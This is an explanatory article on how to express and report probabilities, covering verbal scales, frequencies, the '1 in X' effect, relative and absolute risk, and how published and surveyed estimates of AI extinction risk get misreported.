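| Statement about global warming | Scientists out of 100 whom readers expected to agree | Readers who focused on it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |
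| It is likely that it will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

"Unlikely" and "10–33%" are nearly equivalent on the IPCC's scale, yet people believed that about 20 more scientists agreed with the statement that used numbers. The wording did not significantly affect how worried people were, but in another experiment "a small probability" did raise concern. The difference in perceived agreement disappeared for a forecast of temperatures under high greenhouse gas emissions.

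Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases, such as "a small probability", for low probabilities that have scientific support. This advice is hard to follow neutrally for AI. Someone who considers the idea of AI causing extinction baseless will object to "There is a small probability that AI will cause human extinction", because it directs attention to extinction. Someone who thinks a 5% chance is an emergency will object to "It is unlikely that AI will cause human extinction", because it directs attention away from extinction. Using a number doesn't solve the problem, because "10–33%" drew readers' attention to the event as strongly as "a small probability" did. The writer has to decide whether the point is that the event could happen or that it probably won't. Negative wording is right when the point is that it probably won't, as in Juanchich and colleagues' example that current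 climate change is unlikely to be natural.

### Scales built from ordinary usage

If readers won't adopt an institution's definitions of probability phrases, it could define the phrases the way readers already use them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built such scales, or lexicons, from survey answers. In their preferred method, each person gives a lowest, highest and best value for a phrase. The researchers turn these into a curve that peaks at the best value and falls to zero at the other two, showing how well each probability fits the phrase for that person. They then average the curves across the sample and set the boundary between "unlikely" and "likely" where the two average curves cross, so that each probability goes to the phrase that fits it best.

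About 340 Americans' answers produced these ranges:

| Phrase | IPCC | Lexicon from ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then checked the lexicon against British and Australian readers' interpretations of the IPCC's sentences. Between 45% and 50% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's. Part of that gain comes from the wider ranges, since a range of 25 points will include more answers than one of 10. Oddly, the lexicon also classes an event with a 45% chance as "likely", although it will probably not happen. This is because the lexicon covers the whole scale with only four phrases and reserves none for the middle.

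A second study, by Ho and colleagues, concerned intelligence analysts, who use such phrases in their work. The American and British scales it examined differed on every phrase. "Unlikely" meant 20–45% on the American scale and 15–20% on the British one, which had no phrase for some ranges, such as 85–90%. The researchers derived a lexicon from 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The British analysts' interpretations matched the Canadian lexicon 79% of the time, the American scale 53% and the British scale 56%. The samples were small, but the results are a reason not to assume that professionals share a vocabulary.

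A lexicon based on ordinary usage is poorly suited to AI catastrophe because its lowest category runs from 0 to 15%, which groups a one in a million chance of extinction with a one in seven chance. People's averaged interpretations of extreme words are never very extreme, so no survey of usage will produce a common phrase for 0.1%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that some words may have to be reserved for ranges such as 0–1%. Writers would need to include the number each time, since readers couldn't be expected to guess it.

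### Does a number promise too much precision?

*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that intelligence organisations adopted policies for expressing probability after the intelligence failure that preceded the 2003 Iraq war, and that virtually all of them chose standardised words. The usual argument against numbers is that they look as if someone measured or calculated them. This objection is stronger for AI than for climate, because no long record or well-tested physical model supports a figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe.

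Budescu and colleagues reply that the precision of a statement should match the precision of the evidence, and that a range can do this better than a word. They propose letting authors narrow the standard range when they know more. One event might be "likely (66–85%)" and a better understood one "likely (80–90%)". Readers in their experiment did notice the difference. When the printed ranges were narrower, people's own ranges for "very likely" shrank from 23 points to 11. The same method works in the other direction. If AI researchers can't defend anything tighter than 1–30%, then 1–30% is the honest figure, and it tells a legislator how little they know. "Unlikely" would hide that. (A range can also reflect experts who disagree with one another, which is a separate matter from one expert's uncertainty.)

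Vague words can also mislead by conveying much more uncertainty than the writer has. When the IPCC wrote that recent temperatures were "very likely" the highest in centuries, it can hardly have meant a probability as low as 70%, but a quarter of readers took it to mean less than that.

Numbers can be ambiguous too. Ho and colleagues point out that people can read a single figure as "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly", so Hubinger's "more than 10%" could become "10%" in a headline. Stating both ends of a range removes some of this ambiguity.

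Analysts' resistance to numbers may fade with practice. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit tried putting scores out of ten next to its probability words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that the analysts disliked the idea at first, especially percentages, because the figures might seem scientific. They later got used to it, and the trial's director reported that people paid more attention to the judgements themselves. Some of the reluctance may be more about accountability than precision. Outsiders can check whether events that an agency rated at 80% happened about 80% of the time, which is harder to do for events it called "a serious possibility".

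### One AI warning in three formats

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. One of its judgements was that if defences lagged behind or stayed the same, there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. On the scale that the centre uses, the phrase means 40–50%. Simplified a little, the judgement could take these forms:

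- **Word only:** If cyber defences fall behind, there is a realistic possibility that critical systems will be more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.
- **Number only:** If cyber defences fall behind, there is a 40–50% chance that critical systems will be more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.
- **Word with range:** If cyber defences fall behind, there is a realistic possibility (40–50%) that critical systems will be more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

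None of the experiments above tested "realistic possibility", so the following is a prediction. The first version would probably produce the widest spread of estimates. Even a specialist could misread the phrase, because it meant 25–50% on the older British military scale that Ho and colleagues examined. Lay readers have no scale in mind, and many would assume something well below 40%, since people seldom use "possibility" for an event that is nearly as likely as not. But because the phrase is positive, they would at least think about the systems becoming vulnerable rather than reasons they wouldn't.

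The second version should bring the estimates much closer together and keep attention on the event. But some readers will assume the centre calculated the figure, when it is the analysts' judgement. Others may take 40–50% to mean that nobody knows.

The third version is the best choice on the evidence. Wintle and colleagues' results suggest that most readers would adopt the printed range, and the words "realistic possibility" remind them that a person made the judgement. Readers also learn the centre's vocabulary, which helps when they meet the phrase again without a number. The case for printing a numerical range doesn't depend on whether "40–50%" or "4 to 5 in 10" is easier to understand.

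Changing how a probability is expressed doesn't clarify the event it refers to. "More vulnerable" could mean one extra successful attack a year or a collapse of the power grid, and two officials could agree on 45% while imagining different events. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define the event as precisely as they can before giving its probability. Only the centre could do that here, for example by naming the systems it means and the kind of attack they could no longer withstand.

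## Percentages, frequencies and odds

A writer can express the same probability as 10%, 10 in 100 or 1 in 10. People often call the last form "odds", although strictly the odds are 9 to 1 against. Medical researchers have tested these formats on patients and the public for decades. They distinguish frequencies with a fixed denominator, such as "10 in 100" and "4 in 100", from the "1 in X" format, where only the second number changes, as in "1 in 10" and "1 in 25". They have also tested icon arrays, which are grids of small icons, usually 100, with some coloured differently to represent the people affected.

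The traditional advice is to use frequencies instead of percentages, especially for readers with low numeracy. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which presents a short card explaining the risks and benefits of AI systems, repeats this advice and recommends "3 out of 10" over "30%". The Making Numbers Meaningful review supports a much narrower claim. The table gives the review's main results on these formats. They come from Ancker and colleagues, except for the results on differences between risks, which come from *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025).

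| Comparison | Result | Evidence (number of findings) |
|---|---|---|
| "10 in 100" or 10% | The chance seems equally large | Strong (6) |
| "1 in 10" or either of those | The chance seems larger with "1 in 10" | Strong (22) |
| Full icon array or a number | The chance seems smaller with the array | Strong (12) |
| Only the coloured figures or a number | The chance seems larger with the figures | Strong (4) |
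| Working out the difference between two risks | Easiest with fixed denominators | Strong (5) |
| Picking the larger of several risks | Perhaps easier with fixed denominators than with "1 in X" | Weak (4) |
| Reading or remembering one risk | No clear winner | Conflicting (6) |

"Strong" means that credible studies mostly agreed on the direction of an effect, not that the effect was large. The review gives no average effect sizes.

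### Where frequencies help

A writer can give a single probability as "10%" or "10 in 100" without changing how large the risk seems. One large study of tables about medicines found that people read percentages more accurately than frequencies. But readers do better with frequencies when they have to calculate. In four of the five findings on differences, more people got the right answer from numbers such as "25 in 100" and "5 in 100" than from percentages or "1 in X". Even so, Benda and colleagues think it is better to do the subtraction for the reader.

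Extra decimal places don't help in any format. In one large study, each extra decimal place, up to three, made a cancer risk harder to remember. Another study found that extra digits made a risk seem larger. An estimate of 9.97% is therefore better written as "about 10%", particularly if it is somebody's judgement.

Frequencies and icon arrays suit human extinction poorly, because there is no group of people to count. If a newspaper showed a 10% chance of human extinction as an icon array with ten of 100 figures in red, many readers would probably think that a tenth of humanity would die. The estimate means a 10% chance that all 100 figures turn red and a 90% chance that none do. A caption could explain that each figure represents a possible future, but that may not be enough to prevent the misreading, and a plain percentage avoids the problem.

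Icon arrays are more useful for risks that affect some people and not others, such as fraud or job loss. Printing a full array beside "4 in 100" didn't change how likely the event seemed, but showing only the four coloured figures made it seem more likely, so it is fairer to show the other 96 too. People remember arrays of human figures better than arrays of blocks, and they can compare two risks more easily when the coloured figures are grouped together rather than scattered.

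### Natural frequencies

The best case for frequencies comes from problems that combine several probabilities. Suppose that 0.1% of an AI company's users are trying to build a weapon, and that the company's filter flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged user is trying to build a weapon is about 8%, though it is easy to mistake it for 90%. The correct answer is easier to see with frequencies. Out of 100,000 users, the filter flags 90 of the 100 who are trying to build a weapon and 999 of the 99,900 who are not.

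Natural frequencies restate the same problem using counts from one group. Of 10,000 users, 10 are trying to build a weapon, and the filter flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the other 9,990. Of the roughly 109 people it flags, only 9, or about 8%, are trying to build a weapon.

A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017) found that about 24% of people solved problems of this type when they saw natural frequencies, compared with about 4% when they saw probabilities. Since about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies, a legislator who needs to know how many flagged users are dangerous should be told the answer, 9 out of 109, instead of having to work it out.

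The improvement doesn't appear in every experiment. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior* reports an experiment in which about 14.5% of people correctly solved a problem about internet security, whichever format they saw. The question was loosely worded, and some people answered "not likely" or "very likely", which the researchers had to mark as wrong.

Just mentioning a group of people does not seem to help. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reviews experiments in which people did no better with percentages of a group ("1% of users") than with the chance of a single event. The benefit seems to come from counting everyone from the same starting group, so that readers can see the 9 and the 100 side by side. "10 in 100" on its own has no such structure, which may be why the advice to use frequencies works for some problems but not for a single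 risk.

### The "1 in X" effect

The inflated impression that "1 in X" gives is called the "1-in-X effect". Pighin et al. (2023) note that researchers have found it in different populations and languages, although its size varies. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) retested the effect and found it weaker than earlier work had suggested. The effect may occur because "1 in 20" brings to mind a single person, and readers can easily imagine being that person. Adding a full icon array to the number reduces the effect in some conditions.

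The effect matters for AI because people quote p(doom) in both formats. "A 1 in 10 chance of extinction" will probably sound somewhat worse than "a 10% chance of extinction", even though both state the same probability. If two sides in a debate use different formats, part of their disagreement may come from the wording.

"1 in X" can also make risks harder to rank, because a larger X means a smaller risk. Suppose a briefing puts the chances of three kinds of AI incident at 1 in 8, 1 in 25 and 3 in 200. A hurried reader may see the 200 and think the third is the most likely. Expressing the chances as 125, 40 and 15 in 1,000 makes the order obvious.

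Readers can also go wrong by looking only at the first number. In an experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997), people rated cancer as riskier when told that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told that it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second death rate is almost twice as high. This error makes "5 in 100" seem larger than "1 in 20", which is the opposite of the "1 in X" effect. It is therefore hard to predict which way a list with mixed denominators will mislead people.

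Experiments give mixed support for using matching denominators to help people rank risks. Two credible studies found that people picked the larger risk more often when the denominators matched, but two others found no difference between matching denominators and "1 in X". In one of those two, "1 in X" worked better than percentages. Ancker and colleagues describe another study in which people ranked risks poorly when the denominators differed, and icon arrays didn't help.

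Using the same denominator for every risk is a safe rule, but it becomes awkward when the risks differ enormously. To compare a 1 in 10 chance with a 1 in 10 million chance, a writer would have to use "1,000,000 in 10 million" and "1 in 10 million". It is simpler to keep the original figures and add that the first is a million times as likely.

### The contraceptive pill scare of 1995

In October 1995, the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, "third-generation" contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of blood clots in the legs or lungs compared with older pills. The warning went to doctors and pharmacists and was soon in the news, and many women stopped taking the pill.

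The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who often uses this case to teach risk, gives the underlying numbers as about 1 woman in 7,000 on the older pills and 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. There are two ways to compare them:

- **Relative risk:** 2/7,000 divided by 1/7,000 is 2, so the risk doubled, or rose by 100%.
- **Absolute increase:** 2/7,000 minus 1/7,000 is 1/7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points.

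Both are correct. For every 100,000 women on the newer pills, about 14 more would have a clot each year, but women could not work that out from "doubled". Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pills, estimated at the time at about 60 in 100,000, or roughly 4 in 7,000. A woman who stopped taking a third-generation pill for fear of clots and then became pregnant had therefore doubled her risk.

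Relative figures affect people's intentions more than absolute ones do, and they also make a benefit seem larger. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) finds strong evidence that a treatment seems more effective when people read that it cuts a risk by 50% than when they read that it cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. Two ways of presenting the same absolute change can also have different effects. People worried less about a side effect when they read that 3 more people in 100 would have it, on top of the usual 10, than when they had to compare 13 in 100 with 10 in 100.

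Relative figures can help people compare options. In one credible study, people were better at choosing the more effective of two treatments when they saw the percentage by which each reduced the risk. Similarly, a legislator who learns that one safeguard halves the risk of an attack and another cuts it by a quarter can tell which is more effective, but not whether either is worth its cost.

### When an AI model "triples" a risk

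Imagine a news story reporting that a new AI model triples the chance of a successful biological attack. Without the baseline, the claim could mean almost anything:

| Yearly chance without the model | If the model doubles it | If the model triples it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0003% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 40% | 80% | Impossible |

Tripling adds 10 percentage points to the yearly risk in the third row and 0.0002 in the first. The last row is a useful check, because a risk above one third cannot triple.

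A small absolute increase can still justify action if the harm is great enough. A rise in annual probability from 0.1% to 0.3% would be tolerable for a brief website failure but alarming for a pandemic. The pill scare shows that people need to know the baseline to decide whether a doubled risk warrants action.

The baseline must also describe the same event as the claim. Suppose 5 of 50 novices complete a laboratory task without AI, and 10 of another 50 complete it with AI. The AI has doubled the success rate on that task from 10% to 20%, but the experiment would not support a headline saying that it "doubles the risk of a biological attack". An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, materials and many further steps.

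The expected number of successful attacks also depends on how many groups try. If 20 groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If a model triples each group's chance of success, that becomes about one every 17 years. If the model also leads twice as many groups to try, it becomes about one every 8 years. This is a sixfold increase, so reporting only the tripled chance of success would understate the added risk.

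Rare AI harms often have no reliable baseline. A writer can then give the available numbers and say what is missing: "With the model's help, 10 in 50 novices completed the task, compared with 5 in 50 without it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often this leads to an attack." This is longer than "doubles the risk", but it gives readers the result without encouraging them to guess a baseline.

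### How much AI risk the public reports

Format also matters when people give numbers rather than read them. Polls often ask the public how likely AI is to cause extinction, and advocates quote the answers as evidence of public concern. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that Americans' most common estimate of the risk by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. So the same poll could support "Americans most often put the risk at 1%" or "half of Americans put the risk at 15% or more".

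The answer scale can also prevent people from giving their actual estimate. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents gave the chance of AI causing extinction "in the next decade or two" on a slider from 0 to 100%. The slider started at 0 and moved in steps of 1%. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose between 0 and 1%, which is ten times their estimate.

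*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an article by the research group AI Impacts, compares several ways of answering a question about AI risk. It covers four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Respondents first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. One argument, the control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

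In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability before and after the arguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. AI Impacts reports that the average "increased by about 1.3%", which could mean an absolute or a relative change. From the overall average of 24%, a rise of 1.3 percentage points would lead to 25.3%, and a relative rise of 1.3% to about 24.3%. Either change is small, but the group probably meant percentage points.

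In the first, smaller poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of the 40 people whose answers the group describes, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. The group removed the counterarguments from later rounds, and estimates then rose slightly overall. A claim that "arguments about AI risk persuade people" would therefore depend on whether people also heard the counterarguments.

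The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people who warn about AI use it constantly. A reader of the article suggested that the experts' numbers may have reassured respondents. The argument mentioned experts who gave extinction a chance of, for example, 5%, but the median respondent had started at 11%, so more than half already had estimates above 5%. AI Impacts didn't test this explanation, but anyone with the data could check whether people who started below 5% raised their estimates.

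The ranking of the arguments is also shaky. If the main poll divided people equally among the arguments, only about 45 people read each one, and about nine of them raised their estimates. The music argument was among the three least effective at raising estimates but among the three rated most compelling. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. The group calls the work "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

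The answer format had a clearer effect. People typed a number, moved a slider or clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to land on the same point twice. Those who clicked buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read any argument. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, thinks buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

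Part of that gap could also come from how the researchers turned ranges into numbers. To calculate changes, they treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which for 5–25% is √(5 × 25), or about 11%. The ordinary midpoint is 15%. If they converted the first answers the same way, a person who clicked that button while thinking "about 15%" would count as 11%.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

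A much larger effect appeared in a survey linked to a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and people with good forecasting records answered questions about threats to humanity. In the survey, the institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates. According to Williams, the graduates came mostly from the UK and the United States.

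When these graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

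| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The effect is far larger than any found in the medical experiments, although those mostly measured how people interpreted probabilities that others gave them.

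Both the answer format and the examples changed between the surveys, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The "1 in X" format makes it easy to enter large numbers, whereas hardly anyone would type 0.0000033%, the equivalent of 1 in 30 million. The examples may have mattered as much, since those about lightning and presidents gave respondents several tiny probabilities to compare with that of extinction. Readers of the announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving some people the same rare events as percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6).

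The direction of the change fits the "1 in X" effect. If "1 in 1,000" feels like a higher chance than "0.1%", someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" will need a larger X. But the effect is modest in the medical research and couldn't by itself account for a factor of 600,000.

Neither answer is a reliable measure of what people believe. The reader who commented on AI Impacts' poll doubted that the typical person expects a 1 in 9 chance of extinction, because the world would then look quite different. The low answers are also hard to take literally. They make extinction from AI a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president, and few people have any feeling for the difference between 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 30 million. Most respondents have probably never put a number on the risk, so when a pollster asks, they work one out from whatever the scale and the examples suggest.

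A poll figure for the public's p(doom) therefore depends partly on the answer format. An advocate could report that the public sees a 2% chance of extinction from AI, and a sceptic that it sees a 1 in 30 million chance, using answers from the same group of graduates. The 2% also isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' median of 11%, because AI Impacts included disempowerment, set no end date and asked people to assume that very advanced AI would exist.

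Changes over time are more informative if the pollster keeps the question, the scale and any examples the same. In a single poll, the pollster could randomly split the sample in half, give each half a different format and publish both results. A journalist can at least report how people answered: "College graduates put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 2% when they answered in percentages, and at 1 in 30 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered as '1 in X'."

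## Reporting expert estimates that disagree

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X on 8 September 2026, writing that the people who build AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to the post.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that a very similar earlier warning, Jan Leike's May 2024 post on resigning from OpenAI, drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg's explanations for the difference in audience include Hubinger's public backing, growing hostility to data centres, and an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is no evidence for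 or against the 10%.

According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but people outside increasingly heard it as a safety alarm, like one from an aircraft maker. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, assume that "10%" from an alignment science lead is an expert estimate. The computer scientist Cal Newport went further in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where he took the posts to mean that Anthropic was knowingly building a weapon of mass destruction. These are commentators' impressions, not measurements of how readers understood the figure.

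Hubinger leads research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. So his job gives him special knowledge mostly about whether Anthropic can keep a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) under control, rather than about the 10% estimate. He wrote in his post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A legislator could ask Anthropic for evidence about that, but nobody can supply comparable evidence for the 10% estimate, which is what the headlines reported.

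### What a p(doom) figure has to state

A p(doom) figure has a definite meaning only if the reader also knows:

- what event it covers
- by when the event would happen
- what has to be true for the estimate to apply
- whose estimate it is
- how that person or group arrived at it

Some people use "doom" to mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes are similarly bad.

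Writers almost immediately misreported the period Hubinger's estimate covered. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036, while Coxon had written "by the end of the decade". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) did the same, a few lines after quoting Hubinger correctly.

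A headline that reports a 10% chance over ten years as a 10% chance by the end of 2030 more than doubles the estimated risk for that period. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over ten years includes about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. At the yearly rate the headline implies, the ten-year risk would be about 22%. If the danger comes mainly from systems that nobody has built yet, less of the risk falls in the early years, so the headline overstates it even more.

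Conditions matter just as much, and people leave them out more often. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently *if* it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that they would do so without adequate alignment, and a 50% chance that this would kill everyone. Assuming no other route to extinction, the researcher could give three different figures:

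- 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) for extinction within ten years
- 20% (0.4 × 0.5) if somebody builds superintelligence
- 50% if somebody builds it without adequate alignment

All three express the same beliefs. A journalist who compares one researcher's 10% with another's 50% may be reporting a disagreement that doesn't exist.

Reports can also misstate whose estimate they are quoting. Hubinger used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" for the numerical estimate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) attributed a warning about "this decade" to three researchers together, although only Coxon had used that deadline. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger, a serving manager, as a former employee, which made the statement look like a departing critic's.

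### Five well-known figures

The table applies the first three items on the list to figures that circulated in September 2026. Its sources are Axios and, for Sam Altman, Shendruk. All five figures are personal judgements.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given |
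| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None given | None given |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | More than 0% | Human extinction | None given | None given |

Hubinger's statement is the most complete, despite the criticism it received. Altman's is consistent with almost any estimate, since someone who puts the risk at one in a billion and someone who puts it at 99% would both agree with it.

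Amodei's figure shows how a vaguely described event can become more specific when others report it. Three days after Coxon's post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei's words could also cover a permanent dictatorship, or a disaster that most people survive. A research organisation that specialises in forecasting made this change, so a busy reporter could certainly make it too.

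News reports can also omit the period an estimate covers. In a December 2024 interview, Hinton said his 10–20% estimate covered about thirty years, but neither of the two Axios articles that quote the figure mentions the period. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". That remark about his method belongs beside the number because it answers the last question on the list.

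A chart that lines up expert estimates of p(doom) makes them look like measurements of the same quantity. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart accompanying a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, includes a warning that conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary. It groups people by their reasoning about whether anyone can control AI, which is better than sorting them by number alone.

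### What the surveys asked

In a survey, at least, everyone answers the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth wave. The organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed leading figures in that field in February 2026, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

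| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| Summit, February 2026 | Leaders in work on existential risk | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | An AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | 62% |
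| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Superforecasters | The same event | 70% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | The public | The same event | 35% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2050 | 2% |

The experts on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that AI harm would reach a lower threshold and a 2% chance that it would reach a higher one by the same deadline. "Experts expect an AI disaster" would be a fair headline for the first estimate, and "Experts think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely" would be fair for the second. The lower threshold is not especially high for an event that could happen at any time in 25 years. The estimates also don't apply to Anthropic's draft bill. The bill and the LEAP question both use a figure of about 50 people, but the bill sets damage at $1 billion rather than $100 billion and also counts serious injuries.

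The public gave a lower figure than the experts for the smaller event, but the median American in Rethink Priorities' poll put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, far above the experts' 2% for a less extreme catastrophe by 2050. The polls differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern suggests that laypeople's estimates for a deadly accident and for human extinction differ less sharply than experts' estimates do. Anyone claiming that the public is "more worried" or "less worried" than experts needs to name the event.

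The summit's 25% is easy to misuse. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause, and one respondent attributed most of the probability to the aftermath of technological change, such as nuclear war. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. People who attend a summit on existential risk also tend to already consider the risk large. Even so, their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. Advocates and sceptics could each accurately quote the figure that suits their case, with advocates choosing the mean and sceptics the median.

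The LEAP panel also answered under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median chances of an AI-related catastrophe were:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

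The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but too low for 2030. The table also usefully separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be. Two people who accept the whole table could still give very different overall estimates if one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress most, and experts less. These results don't show whether either group is right about extinction. But someone who expected slower progress than occurred may have given too little weight to the rapid scenario, and should move towards the estimates for that scenario.

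An early LEAP survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, which are a different quantity. A respondent who was sure that progress would fall between two scenarios, and that the panel would split 70 to 30, would enter 30% for the less popular one without believing that it had a 30% chance of coming true. The institute revised its report after a reader pointed this out in November 2025.

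### Small changes of wording in the 2023 survey

AI Impacts varied its extinction question between groups of respondents. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. A second group's question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the median was 10%. A third group answered the first version limited to the next 100 years, and the median was 5%.

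The first two answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming a cause probably raises estimates by making the event easier to imagine. Similarly, people will pay more for insurance against death by terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. A journalist who compares a survey that names a cause with one that doesn't could mistake this effect for a change in expert opinion.

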